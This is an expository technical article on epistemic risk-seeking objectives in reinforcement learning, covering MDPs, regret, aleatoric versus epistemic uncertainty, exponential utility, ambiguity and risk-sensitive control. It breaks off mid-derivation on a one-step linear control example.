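# Epistemic risk-seeking objectives in reinforcement learning

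## Background: learning by acting, and attitudes to risk

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. Each action changes the agent's surroundings and brings a numerical reward, and over many tries the agent learns which actions bring the most reward in total. At the start it does not know how its surroundings respond, so it has to use some of its actions to find out. One way to make it do so is to give it an epistemic risk-seeking objective, under which it values each action at more than the expected reward and adds more when it knows less about the action. This applies economists' notion of a taste for risk to ignorance instead of luck. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) introduced K-learning, an algorithm based on this idea.

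### Markov decision processes

An agent's surroundings are usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. That chance depends only on the present state and action. The agent acts in episodes of L steps, starting again after each one. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and its return is the sum of the rewards it collects in an episode. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) also covers tasks that never end, where later rewards usually count for less, but episodes of fixed length are enough for most of what follows.

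An example MDP has two states, a camp and a ridge, and two actions, staying and walking. Staying gives a reward of 1 in camp and 3 on the ridge, and walking gives no reward. Walking from camp takes the agent to the ridge with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it in camp. Walking from the ridge takes it back to camp. Each episode starts in camp and lasts two steps.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there on, and the best policy comes from working backwards. On the last step the agent should stay wherever it is, so camp is worth 1 and the ridge 3. On the first step, staying in camp is worth 1 + 1 = 2, while walking is worth 0 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. The agent should walk, though walking pays nothing at the time. In general, writing Qₗ(s, a) for the value of action a in state s at step l, and Vₗ(s) for the value of the state under the best policy,

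Qₗ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₗ₊₁(s′), with Vₗ(s) = maxₐ Qₗ(s, a),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and V is zero after the last step. This is the Bellman equation: value now equals reward now plus expected value later. It turns a problem about whole sequences of actions into a chain of one-step problems, which is why nearly every method in the field depends on some version of it.

### Exploration and regret

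The calculation above requires knowing the rewards and the transition probabilities. Suppose the agent knows everything about the camp and the ridge except the reward at the ridge, which it believes is 3 with probability one quarter and 0 with probability three quarters. The average is 0.75, so walking is worth 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, below the 2 for staying. A greedy agent, which takes the best action according to its current averages, stays in camp. It therefore never sees the ridge, so its averages don't change and it stays in camp in every later episode.

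An agent can fall into the same trap without moving between states. A bandit problem is an MDP with one state and one step, where each action ("arm") gives a random reward with an unknown average. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) simulated a greedy agent on three arms that succeed with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the agent tries the worst arm first and succeeds twice, its estimate for that arm rises above the 0.5 it assumes for the untried ones. As it keeps pulling that arm, the estimate settles near 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the extra data give it no reason to try the better arms.

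Regret puts a number on this. If V⋆ is the expected return of the best policy and V(πₜ) that of the policy the agent follows in episode t, then

Regret(N) = Σₜ (V⋆ − V(πₜ)), summed over episodes 1 to N.

If the ridge really does give a reward of 3, the agent that stays in camp loses 0.6 per episode, so its regret grows linearly. With good exploration, regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode goes to zero. For episodic problems with S states, A actions and T total steps of interaction, Belomestny and colleagues give a worst-case lower bound on expected regret of order L√(SAT).

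Bayesian regret is the average of this sum over the possible MDPs, weighted by the agent's prior, which is the probability it gave each MDP before seeing any data. An agent that always stays in camp loses nothing if the ridge is barren and 0.6 per episode if it is rich, so its Bayesian regret is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 per episode. Another agent walks until it first reaches the ridge and then follows the best policy. If the ridge is rich, it loses nothing. If the ridge is barren, it loses 1.8 per attempt on average and needs 1.25 attempts on average, for a loss of 2.25. Its Bayesian regret is 0.75 × 2.25, about 1.7 in total, however many episodes it plays. From the twelfth episode on, this second agent has the lower Bayesian regret, even though the ridge is probably barren.

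Bayesian regret is an average over the prior, so an agent with low Bayesian regret may still do very badly in an MDP that its prior treats as improbable. Researchers generally regard a bound that holds for each problem separately as the stronger result. However, O'Donoghue notes that regret that grows more slowly than time still does so under the wrong prior, as long as that prior did not rule out the truth.

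### Two kinds of uncertainty

Only some of an agent's uncertainty is worth exploring. O'Donoghue illustrates this with a biased coin whose probability of heads, p, the agent has to learn from flips. Uncertainty about p is epistemic because it comes from having seen too few flips. Even once p is known, the next flip is uncertain. This uncertainty is aleatoric because it comes from randomness in the coin itself. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives coin flipping as the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty.

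The agent's posterior is its probability distribution over the unknowns after the data so far. For a coin, a convenient choice is the Beta(α, β) distribution, which has mean α/(α + β). The agent starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then adds 1 to α for each head and 1 to β for each tail. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the posterior is Beta(8, 4), with mean 0.667. If the eleventh flip lands heads, the posterior becomes Beta(9, 4) and the mean rises to 0.692. If it lands tails, the posterior becomes Beta(8, 5) and the mean falls to 0.615. The table follows a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and splits the variance of the next flip (heads counting as 1, tails as 0) into a part due to not knowing p and a part due to the randomness of the coin itself.

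| Flips | Posterior | Mean of p | Standard deviation of p | Variance from not knowing p | Variance from the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | 0.289 | 0.0833 | 0.1667 |
| 10 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.667 | 0.131 | 0.0171 | 0.2051 |
| 100 | Beta(71, 31) | 0.696 | 0.045 | 0.0021 | 0.2095 |
| 1,000 | Beta(701, 301) | 0.700 | 0.014 | 0.0002 | 0.2100 |

Ten times as much data cuts the uncertainty about p by a factor of roughly three but leaves the next flip about as unpredictable as before. The factor of three is in line with the 1/√n rate that the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives for this example.

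In the last column, however, the agent's estimate of the coin's share before any flips is 0.167, while the variance of a coin with p = 0.7 is 0.21. The split describes the agent's current beliefs, which can be wrong about how much uncertainty will remain in the end. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) criticizes the entropy-based split that machine learning researchers commonly use on the same grounds, and finds that they use each of the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different quantities.

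The second complication, which matters more for exploration, is that data reduce epistemic uncertainty only if they are informative about what is unknown. Textbooks often omit this condition when they define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the point with a hidden bit that affects observations in one place but not in another. An observer can learn the bit from a single noiseless observation in the first place, but learns nothing about it from a million samples in the second. If only a small fraction η of the samples comes from the first place, the number of samples needed grows like 1/η. Likewise, the greedy agent in camp is as uncertain about the ridge after a thousand quiet episodes as it was before them.

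### Utility and the certainty equivalent

Economists represent an agent's attitude to risk with a utility function u. The agent applies u to each possible payoff before averaging, and prefers the option with the highest expected utility, E u(X), where X is the option's uncertain payoff. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that any agent whose choices satisfy a short list of consistency axioms behaves as if it maximizes expected utility for some u.

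The shape of the utility function u determines the agent's attitude to risk. Consider a gamble that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability, for an average of 5. If u is linear, the agent is risk-neutral and values the gamble the same as a certain 5. If u is concave, such as √x, each extra unit of payoff adds less utility than the one before. Gaining 5 then matters less than losing 5, so the agent is risk-averse and prefers the certain 5. If u is convex, such as x² for non-negative payoffs, each extra unit adds more utility than the one before, so the agent is risk-seeking and prefers the gamble.

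Expected utilities are in no useful unit, so it helps to convert them back into payoffs. The certainty equivalent of X is the sure amount that the agent values exactly as much as the gamble:

C(X) = u⁻¹(E u(X)).

The certainty equivalent C(X) of the gamble above is 2.5 under √x, 5 under a straight line and 7.07 under x². This ordering follows from Jensen's inequality, which states that E u(X) ≥ u(E X) for every convex u. Applying the increasing function u⁻¹ to both sides gives C(X) ≥ E X. For concave u, the inequality is reversed. A risk-seeking agent is therefore optimistic in the sense that it values an uncertain payoff at or above the payoff's mean.

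### The exponential utility

One family of utilities matters more than the rest here, u(x) = τ(exp(x/τ) − 1), where τ > 0 is the risk parameter. Its inverse is u⁻¹(y) = τ log(1 + y/τ), and substituting gives the certainty equivalent

C(X) = τ log E exp(X/τ).

If X is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², then E exp(X/τ) = exp(μ/τ + σ²/2τ²), so C(X) = μ + σ²/2τ. The agent adds a bonus to the mean that is proportional to the variance and shrinks as τ grows. For other distributions, the same expression gives the first two terms of a series, and the later terms shrink faster than the variance term as τ grows.

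A small τ means strong risk-seeking. For the gamble on 0 or 10, the certainty equivalent is 5.12 at τ = 100, 6.20 at τ = 10, 8.63 at τ = 2 and 9.65 at τ = 0.5. As τ grows without bound, the certainty equivalent approaches the mean and the agent becomes risk-neutral. It approaches the largest possible payoff as τ falls to zero, however improbable that payoff is. A Gaussian has no maximum, so its certainty equivalent grows without limit. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, state both limits in terms of 1/τ.

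The 2019 text of the K-learning paper mistakenly puts the risk-neutral limit at τ → 0 instead of τ → ∞. The mistake is easy to make because τ → 0 does recover the ordinary values of an MDP when no uncertainty is left (σ = 0), as O'Donoghue observes in a later paper, *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023). If σ is fixed above zero, the bonus σ²/2τ grows without bound as τ → 0. Notation also varies between papers, which adds to the confusion. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, write β for 1/τ, so their agent is risk-neutral at β = 0. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025) uses α for −1/τ, so positive values mean risk aversion.

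Another example from Russo and colleagues shows the effect on exploration. An agent has pulled two arms a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third arm five times, with 2. With a Beta(1, 1) prior on each arm, the posterior means are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.43, and a greedy agent pulls the first arm almost indefinitely. If X is an arm's unknown success rate, the certainty equivalents at τ = 0.5 are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.46, so the first arm's is still the highest. At τ = 0.05 they are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.67. The agent switches to the third arm but still ignores the second, because it has little left to learn about that arm, even though its mean is close to the third's.

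### Why the payoffs have to add up

Any increasing convex function would make an agent risk-seeking. The exponential is used because it gives C(X + Y) = C(X) + C(Y) for independent payoffs X and Y. By independence, E exp((X + Y)/τ) = E exp(X/τ) × E exp(Y/τ), and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The property fails for x². A gamble with equal chances of 0 and 10 has certainty equivalent 7.07, but two independent ones together have 12.25, less than the 14.14 that additivity would require.

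The exponential is the only curved utility that satisfies additivity. To show this, let Y be a sure amount c. Additivity then requires C(X + c) = C(X) + c, so making the agent richer by c must not change how it ranks gambles. Two utilities rank all gambles alike only if one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other, so u(x + c) = a·u(x) + b, where a and b may depend on c but not on x. Dividing the second derivative of each side by the first gives u″(x + c)/u′(x + c) = u″(x)/u′(x) for every c, so the ratio is constant. If the constant is zero, u is a straight line; if it is 1/τ, u is the exponential.

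The argument assumes that the agent maximises an expected utility. Without that assumption, other rules are additive too. Mu and colleagues show this for weighted averages of exponential certainty equivalents, and *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics* (2026) covers rules that trade the mean off against the variance. Oddly, rules of the second kind can value a gamble above its largest possible payoff. For example, an agent that valued every gamble at its mean plus its variance would value the gamble on 0 or 10 at 30.

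A Bellman equation needs additivity because it splits a return into reward now and value later. Suppose an agent with utility x² reaches its last step and must choose between a sure 6 and the gamble on 0 or 10. If it has collected nothing so far, it gambles, since the gamble's certainty equivalent is 7.07. If it has already collected 10, the sure option gives 16² = 256 and the gamble gives (10² + 20²)/2 = 250, so it takes the sure 6. The best action therefore depends on past rewards as well as the state. Under the exponential utility, the 10 already collected multiplies the expected utility of both options by the same factor, exp(10/τ), so the choice doesn't change.

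Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) proved a formal version of this in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*. The mean and the exponential certainty equivalents are, up to an increasing transformation, the only measures of the return that vary continuously with its distribution and that a Bellman recursion can optimise exactly in every finite-horizon MDP. An agent can still pursue other goals, for example by including its accumulated reward in the state, but this takes much more computation.

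The theorem applies to rewards that count equally at every step. If a discount factor γ shrinks each later reward, the same gamble is smaller when it comes later, and the agent treats it as though τ were larger, because C(γX) at parameter τ equals γ times C(X) at parameter τ/γ. The agent is therefore less risk-seeking at later steps. A recursion still exists, but as *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) points out, the best action in a given state can then change with time even though the MDP does not.

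## Risk about outcomes and risk about models

The certainty equivalent τ log E exp(X/τ) treats epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty alike. To add value only for epistemic uncertainty, an agent has to average over the aleatoric randomness before it applies the utility function.

### Two places to apply the utility

Let m be one of the MDPs that the agent considers possible, weighted by its posterior, and let R be the return of a policy. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis set out two objectives:

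Utility over outcomes: E[U(R)]

Utility over models: E[U(E[R | m])]

Under utility over outcomes, the agent applies U to each possible return and averages over outcomes and models together. Under utility over models, it computes the policy's expected return in each MDP, applies U to those expected returns, and averages the results over MDPs. With the exponential utility, the certainty equivalents are τ log E exp(R/τ) and τ log E exp(E[R | m]/τ), respectively.

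Equation 3 of the 2019 paper misprints the objective over models. Its inner expectation uses the symbol for the whole belief instead of the symbol for a single MDP. As printed, the equation applies U to one overall mean, and since U is increasing, the best policy is the risk-neutral one. The intended form appears in equation 6 and in the version of the paper that Eriksson and Dimitrakakis published in 2020.

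Suppose τ = 1 and an agent has three options. Option A gives a certain reward of 0.5. Option B is a coin that always lands the same way, but the agent doesn't know which way and thinks each is equally likely. The reward is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Option C is a coin that the agent knows to be fair, with the same rewards.

| | A: sure 0.5 | B: one-sided coin, side unknown | C: known fair coin |
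|---|---|---|---|
| Mean payoff | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Utility over outcomes | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Utility over models | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

B and C both pay 0 or 1 with equal probability, so utility over outcomes gives each of them log((1 + e)/2) = 0.62. Utility over models also gives B 0.62, because B has two possible models with expected payoffs of 0 and 1, but it gives C 0.5, because C has one model with an expected payoff of 0.5. Utility over outcomes therefore responds to both uncertainty about the model and randomness within it, without distinguishing between them. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis describe it as sensitive only to the randomness inside each MDP, but neither of B's models contains any randomness, and B still gets the same premium over its expected payoff as C.

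One trial of B removes its premium, because the agent then knows whether B gives 1 or 0, which is useful if more rounds remain. Over ten rounds, an agent that always takes A collects 5. An agent that tries B first, then stays with it if it gave 1 and switches to A otherwise, collects 7.25 on average. The agent learns nothing from trying C, the fair coin, so C's premium under utility over outcomes never goes away. An agent with that objective would choose C over a sure 0.6 in every round, losing an average of 0.1 each time.

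The premium on B only roughly approximates the value of information, though. It is 0.12 whether the agent has a thousand rounds left or one, but with one round left the information is worthless.

### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance gives the general version of this example:

Var(R) = Var(E[R | m]) + E[Var(R | m)].

This follows from writing the total variance as E[R²] − (E R)², then subtracting and adding the average of E[R | m]² over models. The first two terms equal the average variance within a model, which is the aleatoric part. The last two equal the variance of the expected return across models, which is the epistemic part. Coins B and C both have a total variance of 0.25, which is all epistemic for B and all aleatoric for C. Before any flips, the earlier coin of unknown bias has an epistemic variance of 1/12 and an aleatoric variance of 1/6.

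The certainty equivalent is approximately the mean plus the variance divided by 2τ, using the total variance for utility over outcomes and only the epistemic part for utility over models. The approximation is good even at τ = 1. For the coin of unknown bias under utility over models, it gives 0.542, and the exact value is log(e − 1) ≈ 0.541.

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) applies this split to neural networks with a probability distribution over their weights and an extra random input that represents noise. Uncertainty about the weights is epistemic, and the noise is aleatoric. The paper also gives a version that uses entropy instead of variance, in which the epistemic part is the mutual information between the weights and the prediction.

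In the first test, a network chose new points to label where either its total uncertainty or only the epistemic part was highest. On a simulated two-dimensional system with irregular noise, the epistemic rule reached a test log-likelihood of 1.18 after 150 rounds, against 0.57 for total uncertainty (higher is better). On a regression problem where some regions were noisier than others, the epistemic rule scored −1.79 and total uncertainty scored −1.92. On a third problem the scores were almost equal, because total and epistemic uncertainty rose and fell together. Separating out the epistemic part therefore helps when noise and epistemic uncertainty are high in different places, which is also when an exploring agent needs it.

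Depeweg and colleagues then trained controllers from a fixed batch of data, with separate penalties on the epistemic and aleatoric variance of the cost at each step. On an industrial plant simulator, a controller trained without either penalty did much worse than its model predicted, and penalising epistemic variance alone gave the best trade-off. On a wind turbine simulator, where turbulence strongly affects costs, the best controllers did avoid noise. Avoiding epistemic uncertainty made sense because the controllers could not collect more data. The criterion squares the weights on both variances, so it can only penalise them, whereas an exploring agent should seek epistemic variance.

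Variance measured step by step can be high even when the total return is certain. Suppose a policy earns 1 at the first step and 0 at the second in one model, and 0 and then 1 in another. The reward at each step is uncertain, but the return is 1 in both models. Depeweg and colleagues deliberately chose the stricter step-by-step measure, since low risk at every step implies low risk in total. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis apply the utility to the whole return, which they consider more relevant to long-term planning.

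### Ellsberg's urn and smooth ambiguity

Economists had already observed this distinction in human choices. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described situations in which many reasonable people deliberately violate the standard axioms of expected utility. In his best-known example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, yet would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the opposite. These people seem to dislike not knowing the odds, which economists call ambiguity.

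Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, explain such choices with two functions instead of one. The decision maker ranks options by

E[φ(E[u(X) | m])],

where m is now a possible set of odds. The shape of u gives the attitude to known odds, and the shape of φ gives the attitude to not knowing them. A concave φ means ambiguity aversion and a convex φ means ambiguity-seeking. The table applies the model to bets of 10 on the urn, with u(x) = x and two equally probable cases, one where the 60 unknown balls are all black and one where they are all yellow. It converts the results back into sure payoffs.

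| Winning colours | φ(x) = √x | φ(x) = x | φ(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Black | 1.67 | 3.33 | 4.71 |
| Red or yellow | 6.22 | 6.67 | 7.45 |
| Black or yellow | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

The concave φ reproduces both of Ellsberg's choices, and the convex φ reverses both.

The two objectives of Eriksson and Dimitrakakis are special cases of this formula. Utility over outcomes has a curved u and a straight φ. Utility over models has a straight u and a curved φ, so an epistemic risk-seeking agent seeks ambiguity but is neutral about known odds. In the working-paper version, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) prove that the exponential is the only φ, apart from a straight line, for which adding the same utility to every outcome never changes a ranking. They also show that extreme ambiguity aversion amounts to judging each option by its worst possible model, and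 extreme ambiguity-seeking to judging it by its best. As τ falls to zero, the value of option B over models therefore rises to 1, while that of option C stays at 0.50.

Ellsberg's bettor draws from the urn once, so learning about its contents has no further use. An agent that will draw again could use that knowledge, but if it were averse to epistemic risk, with τ = −1, it would value option B at 0.38, take the sure 0.5 instead, and never find out which way the coin lands.

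### What Eriksson and Dimitrakakis found

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis built two algorithms for utility over models. One plans backwards through a small MDP. It keeps separate action values for every possible model. In each state, it picks the action whose values have the highest average utility across models, then updates each model's values as if the agent will take that action. The belief over models stays fixed during planning, so the plan doesn't account for anything the agent might learn along the way.

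The other algorithm adjusts a policy by following the gradient of the objective, which is a weighted average of the ordinary gradients in each model, with weights proportional to exp(E[R | m]/τ). A risk-seeking agent therefore improves its policy mainly for the models in which that policy already does well. At τ = 1, for example, a model in which the policy earns 1 counts 2.7 times as much as an equally probable one in which it earns 0.

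The order of averaging also matters in the code. The agent has to estimate E[R | m] from simulated episodes, and if it uses only one episode per model, it is again applying the utility to outcomes. For option C, one flip per model gives a value of 0.62. Averaging ten flips before taking the exponential gives 0.51, and the value approaches the correct 0.50 as the number of flips grows.

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis tested the planning algorithm on a gridworld, a small grid of squares that the agent crosses to reach a goal. The penalty is 0.1 for each step and 10 for stepping into water, which also ends the episode. Over about 100 runs, regret rose as the agents became more risk-seeking. Risk-neutral and risk-averse agents did about equally well, though they differed slightly in how often they fell into the water. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis describe the risk-seeking agent as over-exploring.

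This shows that a fixed amount of epistemic risk-seeking can be a bad way to explore, not that epistemic risk-seeking is bad in general. The experiment included a second, almost identical grid with the goal in another place so that some epistemic uncertainty would always remain. Because τ is fixed and the uncertainty persists, the premium never reaches zero, and the agent keeps giving up reward for information it can no longer use. Mistakes were also heavily penalized, with one fall carrying the same penalty as a hundred steps. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis suggest changing the risk parameter over time, and K-learning adjusts τ from episode to episode.

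The second experiment used the gradient algorithm and tested only caution. An investor holds an option whose price doubles or halves at each step, and must decide when to cash it in. There are at most 20 steps, and each step of waiting costs 0.1. The probability of doubling is 0.45, 0.65 or 0.85. Agents with β = −0.01 and β = −0.1 behaved much like a risk-neutral one, but the agent with β = −0.001 was overly cautious, as was one that optimised for its worst models. Since β is 1/τ, −0.001 is the closest of the three settings to risk-neutral and should have produced the least cautious agent. Noise in the training is a more plausible explanation for this result than the agents' risk settings.

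Eriksson and Dimitrakakis made a cleaner comparison in their 2020 paper, using a chain of states with the largest reward at the far end and some chance of falling back to the start. When the chain was the same in every episode, all the methods they tried found the same behaviour, as expected once uncertainty about the chain is gone. In a harder version, each episode used a chain drawn from a distribution, and the agent was not told which one. Only the agent that was risk-averse over models found a good cautious policy in this version.

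### Where the line falls

In the harder version of the chain, it is unclear whether the agent's uncertainty about which chain it faces counts as epistemic. The same question arises if option B is changed so that a dealer picks a two-headed or a two-tailed coin at random before every round. If the agent treats the coin in front of it as an unknown model, the bet is worth 0.62. If it treats the dealer's choice as part of the game, there is one model with an expected payoff of 0.5, and the bet is worth 0.50. In either case the data look like flips of a fair coin and playing does not help predict the next round, so an agent that used the first description would go on exploring this game forever.

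Several recent papers argue that the whole distinction has this problem. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss. The toss is random in most models, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance, so the paper concludes that the two terms have a clear meaning only within a given model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that a richer model can find structure in what a simpler model treated as noise, and *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce supposedly irreducible uncertainty.

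Researchers also disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty within a single model. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner that has narrowed a coin down to two possibilities, always heads or always tails, as in option B. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum under definitions based on how much the possible models disagree, but close to zero under definitions based on how many models remain, which rank a coin that could have any bias as the most uncertain. Utility over models is higher for option B (0.62) than for the coin of unknown bias (0.54), in line with the definitions based on disagreement. That seems right for exploration, since a single flip reveals which way option B's coin always lands.

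There is another way to draw the line, which avoids the question of what is really random. Ask the agent to predict two trials instead of one. It expects two flips of option B to match, and two flips of the fair coin to be independent, even though its prediction for any single flip is the same. In fact, if trials are independent given the model, the covariance between the payoffs of two trials equals the epistemic variance:

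Cov(X₁, X₂) = E[E[X | m]²] − (E X)² = Var(E[X | m]).

This is 0.25 for option B, 1/12 for the coin of unknown bias, and 0 for both the fair coin and the dealer's game, however one describes the game. *Position* (2026), a different paper from the one by Kirchhof and colleagues, argues that joint distributions of this kind are the full representation of uncertainty.

This definition works even for someone who thinks all probability is a matter of belief. *It's all in your head* (2026) defends that view and recovers chance from exchangeability, the judgement that the order of the trials makes no difference. De Finetti proved that anyone who regards an infinite series of trials as exchangeable must predict as if the trials had a fixed but unknown chance. Epistemic uncertainty is then the uncertainty about the other trials that the agent would resolve by observing one.

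*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* reaches a similar conclusion from decision theory. It measures uncertainty as the expected loss of an agent's best available action, and the reducible part as how far that loss would fall with more data. The result depends on the loss function, the learning method and how the agent gathers data, so all three have to be specified. Young makes the dependence on data-gathering explicit by dividing epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that requires data from elsewhere. Young argues that many systems do, in practice, take "reducible by more data" literally, for example when they respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data.

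Economists faced the related objection that bets on models make no sense because no one can observe which model is true. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that people can bet instead on a verifiable event that corresponds to a model, such as which of several experts turns out to be the best informed. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) later gave the theory a foundation for the case where the decision maker believes that data could reveal the true odds. Option B meets that condition because its two models predict different data. In the dealer's game, the data could only reveal a fair coin, so the odds are not ambiguous.

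So I don't think the dependence on a model is fatal for exploration.

An agent always explores with some model, and the practical danger is that the model doesn't fit the problem. The agent can then explore too much, as in the dealer's game, or too little, if the model is too simple. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to curved data. With enough data the agent becomes certain of the best line, so its premium disappears, though it could still learn a lot with a better model. They accept that the two terms remain useful for choosing which data to collect, provided researchers define them and say what they are for.

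Estimating the epistemic part is harder in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and co-authors in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. An agent that relied on such an estimate could easily seek out random outcomes instead of situations where its model is uncertain.

A common estimate of epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement within an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same task. In one experiment, Young trained ensembles of eight networks on a problem where the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because all the networks converged on the same hedged prediction. The networks had learned nothing about the unknown quantity, but an agent that took its exploration bonus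 from their disagreement would have stopped exploring. Ensembles can avoid this if each network starts from a random draw from the prior and training keeps it anchored to that draw, so that the networks continue to differ where the data do not determine the answer.

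## Risk-sensitive control when the model is known

Applying a utility function to outcomes is an older idea than applying it to models. The researchers who developed it assumed that the agent already knows the rewards and transition probabilities, so that all remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, and asked how it should act if it cares about the spread of its return as well as the mean. Howard and Matheson (1972) started this line of work in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, and Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, credit them with the name "risk-sensitive".

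### The exponential-utility Bellman equation

Howard and Matheson's agent maximises the exponential certainty equivalent of its return R. Most papers in reinforcement learning write this with β = 1/τ:

V = (1/β) log E exp(βR) ≈ E[R] + (β/2) Var[R].

A positive β means risk-seeking and a negative β means risk-averse, except in papers that minimise costs, which usually reverse the sign.

Because this certainty equivalent is additive, it has its own Bellman equation:

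Qₗ(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1/β) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(β Vₗ₊₁(s′)), with Vₗ(s) = maxₐ Qₗ(s, a).

The only change from the ordinary Bellman equation is that a certainty equivalent replaces the mean of the next state's value. Working backwards through the episode takes about as much computation as with the ordinary equation.

Howard and Matheson also treated processes that never end, where the agent maximises its certainty equivalent per step. Under a fixed policy, each step of the recursion multiplies the vector of values exp(βV) by the same matrix, whose entries are exp(βr(s)) P(s′ | s). If every state can lead to every other, the vector eventually grows by a constant factor λ per step, where λ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and the policy's certainty equivalent per step is (log λ)/β. This result does not carry over to discounted problems. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026) write in *Approximate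 Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes* that existing methods typically convert the discounted problem into a risk-neutral one with a continuous state, which they can solve only approximately.

The camp and ridge example shows how the choice of action depends on β. Suppose there is also a summit, where staying gives a reward of 6. A third action, climbing, takes the agent from camp to the summit with probability 0.25 and otherwise leaves it in camp. The episode still lasts two steps, and on the second the agent stays where it is. Staying in camp on the first step therefore returns 2 for certain, walking returns 3 with probability 0.8 and 1 otherwise, and climbing returns 6 with probability 0.25 and 1 otherwise.

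| First action | Variance of return | Value at β = −2 (averse) | Value at β = 0 (neutral) | Value at β = 2 (seeking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Walk | 0.64 | 1.77 | 2.60 | 2.89 |
| Climb | 4.69 | 1.14 | 2.25 | 5.31 |

The risk-averse agent stays, the risk-neutral agent walks and the risk-seeking agent climbs. The exact switching points are β = −1.39, below which the agent stays, and β = 0.15, above which it climbs. The mean-variance approximation puts them at −1.88 and 0.17, so it is much more accurate near zero. At β = 2, the approximation gives climbing a value of 6.94, which is more than the highest return the agent can get.

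A risk-sensitive agent plans as if the transition probabilities differed from the true ones. It multiplies the probability of each next state by exp(βV(s′)), rescales the results to add up to 1, and includes a correction for how far the probabilities have moved. At β = 2, the agent plans as if climbing succeeds 99.99% of the time instead of 25%. At β = −2, it plans as if walking succeeds 7% of the time instead of 80%. The agent knows the true probabilities exactly in both cases, so more experience would not change its choice.

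Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) brought attitudes to risk into algorithms that learn from experience. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes their method as transforming temporal differences instead of total returns. A temporal difference is the gap between the value an agent expected at one step and its new estimate from the reward and the next state. Giving more weight to negative differences, for example, makes the learned values cautious. Mihatsch and Neuneier proved that their algorithms converge, but convergence proofs do not establish how quickly an agent learns or how it should explore.

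### Linear systems and the point of breakdown

Engineers developed a parallel theory for systems whose state is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds. In this theory, the next state is a linear function of the present state and the control, plus Gaussian noise, and the cost is quadratic. The best risk-neutral controller is the same as it would be without noise, which is called certainty equivalence. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, showed that the best controller under exponential utility is still linear but depends on the covariance of the noise.

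Whittle (1981) generalised this work and recovered a modified form of certainty equivalence. Moehle (2021), in *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control*, explains this form as a game. The controller plans for a single sequence of disturbances chosen by "nature", which is penalised for choosing implausible sequences. Nature plays against a risk-averse controller and cooperates with a risk-seeking one.

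The smallest example has one step. A number x₀ moves to x₁ = x₀ + u + w, where u is the control and w is standard Gaussian noise, and the cost is u² + x₁². The controller minimises (1/γ) log E exp(γ × cost/2), so here a positive γ means risk aversion. Let m = x₀ + u be the point the controller aims for. For γ below 1, averaging over the noise gives

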